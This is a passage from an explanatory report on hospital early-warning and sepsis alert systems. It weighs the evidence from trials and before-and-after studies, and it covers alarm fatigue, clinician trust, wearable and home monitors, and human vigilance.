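A silent display avoids alert burden in the usual sense, because staff have no alerts to answer. But this also means the hospital can't count responses. If a patient's status turns red and nobody looks at the screen, the hospital has no record that staff missed it.

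### An automatic call to the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines 31 items from the patient's record into a score and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Patients are marked green, yellow or red based on their score, and red begins at about 60. When a patient turns red, a message goes automatically to the rapid response team's mobile devices.

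RWJBarnabas first tried the Epic Deterioration Index at its main hospital and found it too sensitive. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the team in charge adjusted it and decided to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor. The system doesn't send alerts for patients who already receive intensive or comfort care, or for those who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the last six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

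Duke University's hospitals send alerts from their own deterioration model to the charge nurse, who runs a ward during a shift. According to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, the model's score updates every 20 minutes, with a six-hour pause after each notification. The charge nurse receives an average of 8.7 notifications a day, which is manageable. DIHI lists fewer deaths and intensive care transfers as aims but does not report achieving either.

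Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied the New Jersey system in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports these changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| High-risk stays with a response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

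The 18% reduction is in the odds of death, which are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, though Pennic describes it as a reduction in deaths. A death rate of 23.1% corresponds to odds of 0.30. Reducing those odds by 18% gives 0.246, which corresponds to a death rate of 19.8%. The adjusted reduction is therefore about 3.3 percentage points, or 14%, compared with the raw reduction of 4.5 points. Pennic also writes that the study "proved" the value of early visits, but Xi (2026) claims only an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

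One reason for caution is that patients are included in the study according to their index score. Suppose 1,000 patients reached the red range before the change and 231 of them died. After the change, staff who know the score matters may enter vital signs more promptly and completely, so some less sick patients also reach the red range. If 330 such patients joined the group and 5% of them died, the death rate would fall to about 18.6% even though the change had saved nobody. Risk adjustment should remove much of this effect, but only as far as the record shows how ill each patient was.

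The rise in team activations also seems too small to explain the whole benefit. After the change, the team attended about 12 more of every 100 high-risk patients, and after adjustment about 3.3 fewer of every 100 died. If the extra visits explained the whole difference, the team would have saved one life for about every four extra patients it saw, which would be extraordinary. More probably, the team also arrived earlier for patients it would have seen anyway, ward staff became more alert through training, or the patients after the change were less ill in ways the adjustment missed.

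Even with automatic messages, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no recorded team activation. Some of these patients were already in intensive care or had chosen comfort care. In other cases, the team may have looked at the record and decided not to visit the patient. To estimate effective sensitivity, hospitals would need to know how many of these patients fell into each group.

The hospitals were also changing in other ways. RWJBarnabas was in the final stages of moving to Epic's records software when the pilot began, with completion due in October 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Nahass and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital, so their figure would also fall if more dying patients left for hospice care.

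The researchers credit a combination of training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". He may be right, but a before-and-after study can't show it, because none of the hospitals tried the partnership without the algorithm. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that the paper ends with a call for research into which elements of response teams lead to successful rescue.

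### Patients just above and just below the threshold

A patient with a score of 59 is about as ill as one with a score of 61, but at RWJBarnabas only the higher score triggers a call. Patients just below the threshold could therefore show what would have happened to those just above it without the call. Both groups were in the same hospitals in the same months, and the same trained staff looked after them.

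In an invented example, the death rate after the change fell from 12% to 11% among patients whose highest score was 55 to 59, and from 16% to 13% among those whose highest score was 60 to 64. If the second group's rate had fallen by the same proportion as the first's, it would have been 14.7%. The automatic call would then account for 1.7 of the 3 percentage points, and general changes in the hospitals for the rest.

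This comparison also has weaknesses. Yellow patients may have benefited from the same training, in which case the difference between the groups shows the effect of the call but understates the effect of the whole programme. Response teams that spend more time on red patients may neglect yellow ones, which would exaggerate the benefit of the call. Grouping patients by their highest score could also bias the results, because good early care can keep a patient's score from rising past 60, which puts the most successful cases in the comparison group.

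*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applies a *regression discontinuity* design to the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford, using patients from 2021 and 2022. This design looks for a sudden jump in outcomes at a threshold. Sicker patients have worse outcomes on both sides of it, so researchers fit a trend to each side and measure the gap between the two trends there. The alert threshold was 65, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

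The alert went to the patient's nurse and physician but did not require them to take any particular action, as ACSH's *The Epic Deterioration Index* notes. The researchers counted patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's summary of the study, which included 9,938 patients, reports a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the share who had any of these events.

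This is better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison, because training and general improvements don't begin suddenly at a score of 65 and so can't easily produce a jump there. But the estimate comes mostly from patients near the threshold, who number far fewer than 9,938, so it is less precise than that total suggests. It also applies only to patients with scores around 65. A patient with a score of 90 probably already has a nurse and a doctor at the bedside.

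The Stanford study counted a call to the response team as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent, whereas the New Jersey programme was supposed to work by increasing calls. Fewer calls are a good sign if patients recover because the nurse and doctor treated them early. But an alert that brings the doctor to the bedside may also make a call unnecessary without making any difference to the patient. The Stanford outcome did not include deaths, so the 10.4 points can't be compared with the results from the other systems.

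Researchers can also find comparable patients by generating alerts and withholding some of them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes such a study of 2,740 adults on four wards in New York. The system generated alerts for two groups, but sent them to nurses and physicians or to a response team for only one. Flagged patients in both groups were therefore selected by the same test, which avoids the problem of a changing high-risk group. But the researchers did not randomise patients, and with only four wards, one unusually good nursing team could make either group look better.

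### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Taj and colleagues found four studies of deployed machine-learning systems for sepsis that met their criteria, two of them randomised. They describe a trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) of 598 emergency department patients with sepsis. In one group, the model's warning appeared in the record and an automatic message went to a pharmacist. The other group received standard care.

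| | Warning and pharmacist message | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Time to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Days alive and out of hospital, of the first 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

The trial shows that alerts can speed up treatment when the person who receives them has a clear task. A pharmacist who knows a patient may have sepsis can start preparing the drug. But the trial tested the warning and the message together, so it doesn't show whether the warning alone would have saved the 42 minutes. It also took place at a single hospital, and the same staff treated both groups. If warnings about some patients made staff think of sepsis more often in the others, the measured benefit would be smaller than the true one.

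All 598 patients had sepsis, so the results leave out people whom the model flagged wrongly. A false sepsis alert can lead to unnecessary antibiotics or delay another patient's care in a crowded emergency department. Kshatri wants hospitals to track unnecessary antibiotic use as well as whether treatment gets faster. He also suggests that they decide before starting how many alerts would make them pause or retune the system.

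The review by Taj and colleagues has two estimates of the effect of alerts on sepsis deaths, neither of which comes from its two randomised trials. One is the TREWS comparison of prompt and slow responses. The other is from a before-and-after study that used a statistical model to predict how many patients would have died without the alerts. Taj and colleagues declined to average the two estimates because they answer different questions.

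A larger meta-analysis, Kim, Ko and Lim (2024), pooled 22 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments, with 19,580 patients. It found, according to Kshatri, that the risk of death with alerts was 0.81 times the risk without them (95% interval 0.71 to 0.91). Patients also got antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests sooner. The studies were not limited to machine learning, and they differed in design, type of alert, when they started timing and what else the hospitals changed at the same time.

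Pooling studies reduces chance error but doesn't remove an error that most of them share. If many of them compared a period before the alerts with a period after, and sepsis care was improving generally, the average would show fewer deaths even if the alerts did nothing. Alerts can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases of sepsis, which lowers the death rate by adding patients who were unlikely to die. The interval from 0.71 to 0.91 doesn't account for either problem.

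An earlier review by Hwang and colleagues (2020), which Kshatri also describes, found that emergency department alerts varied in accuracy and had inconsistent effects on the quality of care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, warning systems based on vital signs and similar measurements have had mixed results. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies, including some of diagnostic tools. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of those was randomised, and its benefit was concentrated in patients whom the algorithm had rated as high-risk. Taj and colleagues leave out CONCERN, so they understate the randomised evidence for deterioration models, but their general finding seems fair. Alerts often make staff act faster, but it is much less certain that fewer patients die as a result.

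### The model or the extra attention

Hospitals can also reduce deaths without a machine-learning model. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* compares 77,021 patients before a hospital created such a team with 79,013 afterwards. Deaths fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges, although the later patients were on average more seriously ill. The estimated number of deaths avoided depends on what would have happened without the team. At the previous average rate, the hospital would have expected 1,225 deaths, 139 more than the 1,086 that occurred. If the upward trend of the preceding three years had continued, it would have expected 1,350, which is 264 more than occurred, and the risk of death was 0.825 times the risk expected on that trend.

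*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports on an electronic system more like the New Jersey programme. On two ward areas of a British hospital, the system automatically sent abnormal vital signs to the existing response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%). If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Orders not to resuscitate also rose, from 99 to 135, so the fall in deaths did not depend on excluding dying patients.

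The table lists these results alongside those of the machine-learning systems. The reductions for CONCERN and for Subbe and colleagues were calculated for this report from the published death rates, and the reduction for Nahass and colleagues was calculated from the adjusted odds.

| | What selected the patients | Who had to respond | Compared with | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New response team | Staff on the wards | A new team | Earlier years, adjusted for trend | 18% |
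| Subbe and colleagues | Abnormal vital signs | Existing team | Earlier patients | 20% |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Model | Remote nurses, then the team | Hospitals still waiting | 16% |
| Nahass and colleagues | Model | Existing team | Earlier patients | 14% |
| CONCERN | Model | Nobody in particular | Randomly chosen units | 42% |

Apart from CONCERN, the programmes with a model did no better than those without one. If choosing patients better were the main source of benefit, the Advance Alert Monitor and the New Jersey programme should have outperformed the programmes without a model. The comparison is rough, because the groups of patients range from everyone in a hospital to only those above a threshold. The New Jersey hospitals also had response teams before they introduced the index, so their reduction is in addition to any those teams had already achieved. Still, the figures are what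 one would expect if most of the benefit came from getting experienced staff to the bedside sooner, rather than from the exact method of choosing patients.

None of these studies separates the model's effect from that of the rest of the intervention. The Stanford study comes fairly close to isolating an alert, but the effect includes everything the nurse and doctor did afterwards, and an alert based on a much cruder score might have prompted the same care. CONCERN shows what a display can do without added staff, but the units with the display also knew they were in a project about deterioration, which alone can make people more watchful. The BEACON trial uses the same intensive care units throughout, but it compares the model with no model, although many hospitals already have a simple score.

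To measure what the model adds, a hospital group could give every unit the same response team and the same number of visits. Half of the units would use the model to choose which patients to visit, and the other half would use an ordinary score such as NEWS. Any difference in deaths would come from the choice of patients. A further set of units with the model but no extra visits would show what the staff add.

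Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 20% of high-risk patients die under usual care, that extra visits guided by an ordinary score reduce this to 17%, and that a better model would reduce it to 16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 17% and 16%, the trial would need about 21,600 high-risk patients in each of its two groups, or 43,200 altogether. This is almost as many as Kaiser Permanente's 19 hospitals contributed to the study of the Advance Alert Monitor. Randomising whole units instead of individual patients would require even more.

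## Interviews and surveys on why users keep or abandon an alarm

Trials measure what an alert does while staff are using it, but staff can stop paying attention to it and hospitals can switch it off. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 clinicians about what they would want from a new sepsis alert. One nurse in Pennsylvania remembered an earlier alert that had picked up trends too slight for nurses to notice. She thought her hospital had dropped it because it went off so often and was not always right.

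An alarm log can show that nobody answered, but rarely why. Interviews can supply the reasons, although people don't always do what they say, and those who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse.

### Alerts that clinicians can check for themselves

Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, which makes it a good case for studying why users keep an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital.

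The hospital's previous sepsis alert was rule-based. It appeared whenever a patient had at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ dysfunction, and it kept returning for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One physician found it irritating because it prompted for another lactate test every time he or a colleague opened the chart, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. All 20 clinicians thought TREWS was better. They may have liked it partly because the old alert was so bad, so clinicians at a hospital replacing a decent alert might like it less.

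Clinicians' limited understanding of the model hardly affected their trust in it, although Henry and colleagues had expected it to cause distrust. Most of the 20 clinicians could not say how TREWS differed from the fixed rule, and some wrongly believed it only compared each reading with a limit. The TREWS page lists the measurements behind each alert and stars the most important ones, but clinicians had little time to study them. They said knowing the model's reasoning in a particular case would not change their decision.

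Clinicians came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients and through recommendations from colleagues or department heads. Some also wanted to see validation studies. One emergency physician would have checked whether the patients in those studies resembled their own.

Clinicians who are only imagining a future system tend to ask for more explanation. Those interviewed by Silvestri and colleagues, like staff in a heart surgery unit described below, wanted to see which variables had driven a prediction. They may overestimate how often they would read an explanation during a busy shift. But an explanation can help a nurse spot bad data, for example when a prediction depends on a blood pressure reading that nobody has updated for hours.

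The TREWS users described the system as a "second pair of eyes". It took over some of the work of tracking every patient, and emergency staff used it to decide whom to see next. They also kept control of the diagnosis, since a physician could confirm an alert, dismiss it or pause it until more information arrived. Several pointed out that the system had no access to what they could see at the bedside.

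These interviews probably overstate how well clinicians accepted TREWS. They come from one hospital, the participants had all kept using TREWS for six months, and clinicians who disliked it may have ignored the invitation. Two of the researchers, Henry and Saria, had helped to develop an earlier version of the score. Usage figures from five hospitals are somewhat reassuring, since clinicians entered an evaluation within an hour for 53% of alerts and within three hours for 73%. But entering an evaluation doesn't prove that the clinician examined the patient.

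### Early warning and trust

After feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the developers of TREWS made this hospital's version wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so it alerted later than it could have. Henry and colleagues think this probably increased trust. A doctor who responds to an alert and finds that the patient's kidneys are failing learns that the alert was worth answering, but if the patient looks well, the doctor may count even a correct early alert as false.

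In the study where 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases, they would on average have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the formal Sepsis-3 onset, which requires worsening organ function. An alert triggered only by organ dysfunction may therefore come after many doctors would have wanted to start treatment.

As an invented example, suppose doctors without an alert start treatment 6 hours after the first sign of organ dysfunction. An alert at that first sign could save up to 6 hours, and an alert 4 hours earlier could save up to 10. If doctors act promptly on 80% of the later alerts, they save an average of 4.8 hours per flagged patient. They would save as much by acting promptly on 48% of the earlier alerts (4.8 / 10). So the earlier alert could be better even if doctors trusted it much less.

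This calculation overstates the benefit of the earlier alert because it leaves out patients who would never have developed organ dysfunction. An early alert flags some of them too, causing more wasted checks and perhaps unnecessary antibiotics. Doctors who have dismissed many early alerts may also come to distrust the obvious ones and respond to them more slowly.

Henry and colleagues did not compare TREWS with and without the delay, so they only inferred the gain in trust. They asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. Some wanted evidence from a trial, and others said they would be persuaded if they dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. A hospital could give staff this experience safely by running the early alert in the background and then showing them how many of the flagged patients developed sepsis.

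### A phone call instead of a pop-up

At Duke University Hospital, the Sepsis Watch model estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis within the next four hours and shows it as a coloured card. A rapid response nurse watches the cards from elsewhere in the hospital, reads the charts of patients at high risk, and phones the emergency physician in charge. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after the launch.

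The nurses trusted the model more than the physicians did. They thought it clearly better than earlier tools, and several enjoyed the investigative work. The physicians complained of false alarms, such as calls about patients whose lung disease had flared up, and one recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Another physician noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably produced a call about an hour later. Such a call reflects what the doctor already suspected, much as alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model did because it used antibiotics as an input.

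The nurses received figures on how well the programme was doing, while several physicians asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught. The nurses saw an alert as a puzzle to work on, but the physicians saw it as an interruption, and one described the calls as "completely disruptive". Three of the eight nurses but only one of the seven physicians had helped to design the programme, which could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

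Even so, physicians said that a call from a person caused less alarm fatigue than a pop-up in the record, which they were more likely to ignore. To keep it that way, the nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, asked whether it was a good time, and mentioned something from the chart to show that they had read it. A pop-up can't easily do any of this. But the nurses' time is expensive, and a physician in the middle of a resuscitation might be out of reach for an hour or two.

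When a high-risk patient's record contained little information, the nurses also sometimes waited for more results before phoning. They were reluctant to pass on an alert they couldn't support, which is also why the TREWS developers had built a similar delay into their software. Sandhu and colleagues regard the nurses' delay as a safety problem because the model performs well in the first hour after a patient arrives.

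Some physicians said that even when they didn't believe an alert, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. A count of confirmed alerts would miss these effects. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whose physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

### How certain clinicians want an alert to be

For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), Barry, Purdue and colleagues spent three days in November 2023 in an intensive care unit for heart and chest surgery patients. They asked 14 nurses, physicians and other clinicians about a planned system that would predict complications such as stroke and kidney injury, and all 14 talked about alarm fatigue.

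The clinicians wanted the system to alert them only when it was very confident. One thought confidence above 75% would be strong. A newer nurse suggested 85% or 90% and doubted that a 50% or 60% chance would be worth hearing about. A critical care physician asked for 99.999999% and said they would ignore any alert below that.

Few detectors could meet even the lowest of these demands without missing most events. The imaginary detector from the theory section would find only 3 of its 10 events if its threshold were high enough for 75% of its alarms to be true. If each alarm had to have at least a 75% chance of being true, the detector would find fewer than 2.

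Taken literally, the answers also imply strange priorities, because a 75% threshold minimises harm only if one false alarm is as bad as three misses. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio used earlier, the break-even PPV is only about 3%.

The clinicians may have had good reason to ask for more, because they expect to notice most complications themselves. Barry and colleagues found that "added clinical value" mattered most to the clinicians, and that a perfectly accurate alert about something staff already know is only extra work. If staff would have caught 9 of every 10 true events in time without the alert, only one in ten true alerts prevents a miss, and the other nine waste as much time as false alarms. The break-even PPV then rises from about 3% to about 32%, which is still far below 75% but much closer to what clinicians say they want.

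The unit already had a sepsis prediction tool, the same one the hospital used on all its wards, but the staff rarely used it. They said it did no better than their own judgement and probably confused sepsis with cardiogenic shock, in which a failing heart can't pump enough blood. The two can look alike, and cardiogenic shock is common after heart surgery. The study didn't measure the tool's accuracy in this unit, but their explanation is plausible, because early-warning models often do worse in intensive care than elsewhere.

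Clinicians in Pennsylvania mentioned lower numbers. One physician told Silvestri and colleagues that a predicted risk of death above 30% might make them more likely to start antibiotics, and that a 33% chance of needing intensive care might prompt them to act faster. These figures are easier to accept because a patient with a 30% risk of dying is seriously ill whether or not they die. The physician also had a particular treatment in mind, whereas a senior nurse in the heart unit wanted to know what staff would be expected to do after an alert, such as draw blood or give drugs for blood pressure.

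In all three groups, some people thought the alert would be most useful to somebody else. Duke's emergency physicians recommended it for trainees and for hospitals with a poor record on sepsis. A clinician in Pennsylvania who often treated infections thought it would help surgeons. An experienced nurse in the heart unit thought it would help new staff, and a new nurse there agreed.

Experienced staff may be right that they gain little from the alarm, since someone who sees sepsis every day is less likely to miss it. But people seldom know about everything they have missed. In the validation study of Epic's second model, the typical flagged case at Michigan crossed the threshold about seven hours before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis. A hospital could use the same comparison to test whether its own experienced staff gain as little as they say.

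### What nurses do with alarms they distrust

Stated demands for near-certainty are a poor guide to behaviour at the bedside, where most of the alarms nurses hear are false. One nurse in the heart unit estimated that 85% of its alarms were false and said staff were ethically obliged to check every one. A physician in the same unit said most providers ignored at least 99% of the messages in the electronic record. Barry and colleagues watched staff respond to alarms but used these observations only as background, so their study doesn't show whether nurses checked alarms as faithfully as that nurse believed.

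In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 27 intensive care nurses at three Chinese teaching hospitals how they responded to alarms. Several admitted taking shortcuts. One said that after hearing an alarm many times, she began to assume it was false and responded more slowly. Another said he was once so tired that he muted a heart-rate alarm without thinking, though he would normally have called the doctor or adjusted the alarm limits.

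A nurse in her first year gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. She said she would silence an alarm without checking if it kept sounding and the patient had been in the unit for several days. But she also described a patient whose alarms had been mostly false until his blood pressure suddenly dropped. She thought he might have died if she had muted the monitor, and she concluded that nurses should never turn alarms off.

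She may have meant both. She may accept silencing an alarm for a few minutes but not the more drastic step of turning it off. Or the near miss may have changed her mind but not yet her habits. Either way, a questionnaire asking whether nurses should silence alarms would have recorded only what she thinks nurses should do.

The most serious behaviour came up in stories about other people. One nurse had seen colleagues turn off blood pressure monitoring, so that no alarm would sound however low the pressure fell. She also described a colleague who had silenced a blood pressure alarm and was facing away from the patient when the pressure dropped. The team resuscitated the patient, who did not recover well. People probably find it easier to report such things about others than about themselves, so interviews may show that a practice exists but little about how common it is.

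The nurses who kept responding often gave reasons unrelated to the alarm's accuracy. They felt responsible for the patient's life, or their team leader insisted that no alarm be left ringing. In an open unit, colleagues also heard the loudest alarms and came over if nobody seemed to be dealing with one. This backup raises effective sensitivity, since a second nurse may respond to an alarm that the first ignores. It would disappear if the hospital sent alarms only to the assigned nurse's phone.

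Poor equipment had the opposite effect. On some old monitors, nurses had to turn a knob through several menus to mute an alarm or change its limits. The first-year nurse said she sometimes got so annoyed that she left an alarm ringing. A hospital might therefore reduce needless alarms by making the limits easier to adjust.

New nurses often couldn't tell which machine was sounding, or dropped everything for a trivial alarm. Experienced nurses changed an infusion before it ran out, so the pump never alarmed, and knew from an alarm's tone whether they could finish their current task first. To an observer, a nurse who finishes a task first may look just like one who has stopped caring. Bonafide and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting their videos of slow responses.

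### Added work and lost discretion

Clinicians dislike alerts that stop them from working until they click something. One clinician in Pennsylvania told Silvestri and colleagues that they had chosen "no suspected sepsis" countless times just to clear the screen. The hospital's log would have counted each click as a response, so response rates for pop-ups can be high even when nobody has thought about the patient. The 89% evaluation rate for TREWS may include some clicks like these.

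Most of the clinicians interviewed there preferred a quiet notice in the chart that they could open when convenient. The CONCERN display did not interrupt anyone, and its trial found fewer deaths. But Barry and colleagues doubt that staff in a busy intensive care unit would notice a score that only changed on a screen. They suggest using visual notices for risks that are hours away and more noticeable alerts for immediate ones.

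Staff in the heart unit also feared having to copy each prediction into the patient's chart. They already entered readings from some devices by hand every hour, and they fell behind when the unit was busy. A model that depends on the chart therefore has the oldest data on the busiest days, when nurses could most use help, and its alerts are then more likely to come late or be wrong.

Some objections were about who makes the decision. Several TREWS users worried that regulators would use such systems to standardise care and force doctors to treat patients they believed didn't have sepsis. At Duke, nurses heard from physicians who feared a lawsuit if they decided against treatment and the patient later developed sepsis. This fear could make an alert look successful, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics only because a dismissed alert would look bad in court still raises the response rate,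 even though the patient may not need the drug.

Other objections concerned control over the alarms. Each nurse in the heart unit set their own limits at the start of a shift but could not change the sensitive alarm for pauses in breathing, which many patients with sleep apnoea set off. Nurses could do nothing about alarms from other people's patients, and they could silence some critical alarms for no more than five seconds.

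Such restrictions protect patients from accidents like the one the Chinese nurse described, but they also prevent nurses from changing a limit that doesn't suit the patient. A hospital could let nurses change limits within a safe range and require a second person's agreement to switch an alarm off. The TREWS developers partly followed this approach by letting clinicians help adjust the alert's sensitivity to their own unit and patients, which the clinicians valued.

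Alarms can also burden staff outside working hours. Clinicians in the heart unit described getting messages at three in the morning when they were off duty, and several refused to wear a smartwatch for work. Sending alerts only to the person currently responsible would avoid this without losing sensitivity. It would not help with the experience of some Chinese nurses, who said that when they were new they dreamed about alarms or still heard them in bed.

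### Wearable monitors on ordinary wards

Nurses on general wards deal with far fewer alarms than nurses in intensive care. In *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, Pan, Dowding and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of continuous monitoring in adults outside intensive care, most of which used wearable sensors. Of the 15 studies that reported how often alarms sounded, 11 found fewer than 5 per patient per day. At that rate, a nurse with six patients would get fewer than 10 in an eight-hour shift. The intensive care units studied by Drew and colleagues had 187 audible alarms per bed per day.

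Pan and colleagues class a share of false alerts above 40% as high, and 7 of the 12 studies that measured the share exceeded that level. Yet in most of the studies that asked them, clinicians or patients found the devices acceptable. This suggests that people's tolerance depends on the number of false alarms as well as the share. If half of all alarms are false, a nurse makes 2 wasted checks a day for a patient with 4 daily alarms, but more than 90 for a patient with 187.

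The second review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026), was more negative about the alerts. It covered 67 studies and classed each study's findings as good, bad or mixed.

| What the studies looked at | Studies | Good | Mixed | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recognition of deterioration | 39 | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Nurses' workflow and workload | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |
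| Alert burden and staff response | 48 | 14 | 4 | 30 |
| Patients' sense of safety | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort and ease of use for patients | 41 | 28 | 8 | 5 |
| Patients' anxiety, trust and privacy | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The table shows why ward staff can like a monitor but dislike its alarms. Nurses saved time when the device replaced manual measurements and sent its readings straight to the record, especially at night. They lost time when they had to attach sensors, keep a second set of notes or deal with alerts that needed no action. Whether they keep the device may depend on whether they notice the time saved more than the time lost.

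The counts are only a rough guide. Shaw and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so a small pilot counts as much as a large trial. Their selection figures are also inconsistent, because they report excluding 78 of 119 full papers, which leaves 41, but including 67 studies. Many studies appear in both reviews, so the reviews are not independent.

Nurses' views are scarce. The 35 studies that Pan and colleagues reviewed included 65,029 patients but only 323 clinicians, and only 6 of the studies systematically asked clinicians what made the devices hard to use. None used a standard usability questionnaire, so a rating of "acceptable" in one hospital can't be compared with the same rating in another.

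Most patients found the sensors comfortable and felt safer with somebody watching their readings. Some refused a sensor because of discomfort or confusion, or for personal reasons, and others stopped wearing one because the adhesive irritated their skin. A few worried that nurses would visit them less often. False alerts and unexplained readings can undo the reassurance. Only six of the studies reviewed by Shaw and colleagues looked at anxiety, trust or privacy, so the uniformly good results for patients' sense of safety may partly reflect what researchers chose to ask.

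### Alarms at home

Both reviews left out monitoring at home, where the person who answers the alarm may also have to sleep beside it. Unlike nurses, the parents of a child with epilepsy usually have no next shift to take over the alarm.

Suppose two families use the same seizure detector (the figures are invented). It flags 90% of convulsive seizures and gives a false alarm every fifth night. One child has two seizures a month and the other has two a year.

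| | Two seizures a month | Two seizures a year |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per year | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| False alarms per year | 73 | 73 |
| PPV | 23% | 2.4% |
| False alarms for each seizure detected | 3.4 | 41 |

False alarms wake both families equally often, but the second family gets up needlessly 41 times for each seizure the device detects. If the second pair of parents matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, as most participants did in one laboratory experiment, they would miss nearly every seizure. Answering every alarm still makes sense if they think a missed seizure is more than 41 times as bad as a needless waking, as they may well do if they fear a seizure could kill their child.

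Frightened parents can therefore keep using a device at a PPV that few hospital clinicians say they would accept. But each waking becomes harder on them as they grow more tired, and after months without a seizure the danger may seem more remote. They might then switch the detector off, or leave it on and stop getting up when it sounds.

Control over the settings matters more for a person who wears a glucose sensor, because the right alarm limit depends on how much warning that person needs. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, raising the low alarm from 70 to 80 mg/dL gives ten more minutes to eat something. It also causes an alarm on every night when glucose dips to 75 and recovers on its own. Someone who always sleeps through low glucose might gladly accept those extra alarms, while someone who always wakes up might find them intolerable.

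The case for letting people choose their own alarm limits is also stronger at home than in a hospital. A nurse who mutes an alarm gets some quiet while the patient bears the risk, but an adult with diabetes bears both the disturbance of the alarm and the risk of muting it, and so has good reason to balance them carefully. The argument is weaker when a parent sets the alarm for a child, or when low glucose has already impaired the wearer's judgement.

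Surveys of current users can badly overstate how well people tolerate a home device, because they leave out those who gave it up. Suppose 100 families buy the seizure detector. Half get 2 false alarms a month and half get 10, perhaps because their children move more in their sleep. Within a year, 40 families from the second group give up. A researcher who surveys the remaining 60 will find an average of 3.3 false alarms a month, although the average among all the buyers was 6. If 54 of the 60 say the alarms are acceptable, the researcher will report 90% acceptance, even though only 54% of the families who bought the device still use it and find its alarms acceptable.

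## Whether a detector and a human reviewer do better together

The argument for pairing an automated detector with a human reviewer has five premises:

- A machine can watch all day, while people who watch for rare events start to miss them.
- The reviewer knows things about the patient that the detector doesn't.
- The two make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.
- The reviewer has time to check what the detector flags.
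- The reviewer will overrule the detector when it is wrong.

The hypothetical reviewer could filter out most of the detector's false alarms only if all of the last four conditions held. On a real ward, any one of them can fail even when the others hold.

### Watching for rare events

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump. They missed more jumps as the session went on, and this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was clear after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay closer attention had no effect.

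Rare events are harder for a reviewer to spot. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which observers looked for one disk slightly larger than the rest, and the share of trials with such a disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Observers missed a larger share of the large disks when these were rarer, and emergencies on a ward are even rarer than the disks in this experiment.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. In some experiments, observers became worse at telling targets from non-targets (a fall in d'). In others, d' stayed the same but observers raised their threshold, becoming more reluctant to report doubtful signals. Observers may also stop looking at the display. An audible alarm should help most with this problem, because it draws their eyes back to the screen.

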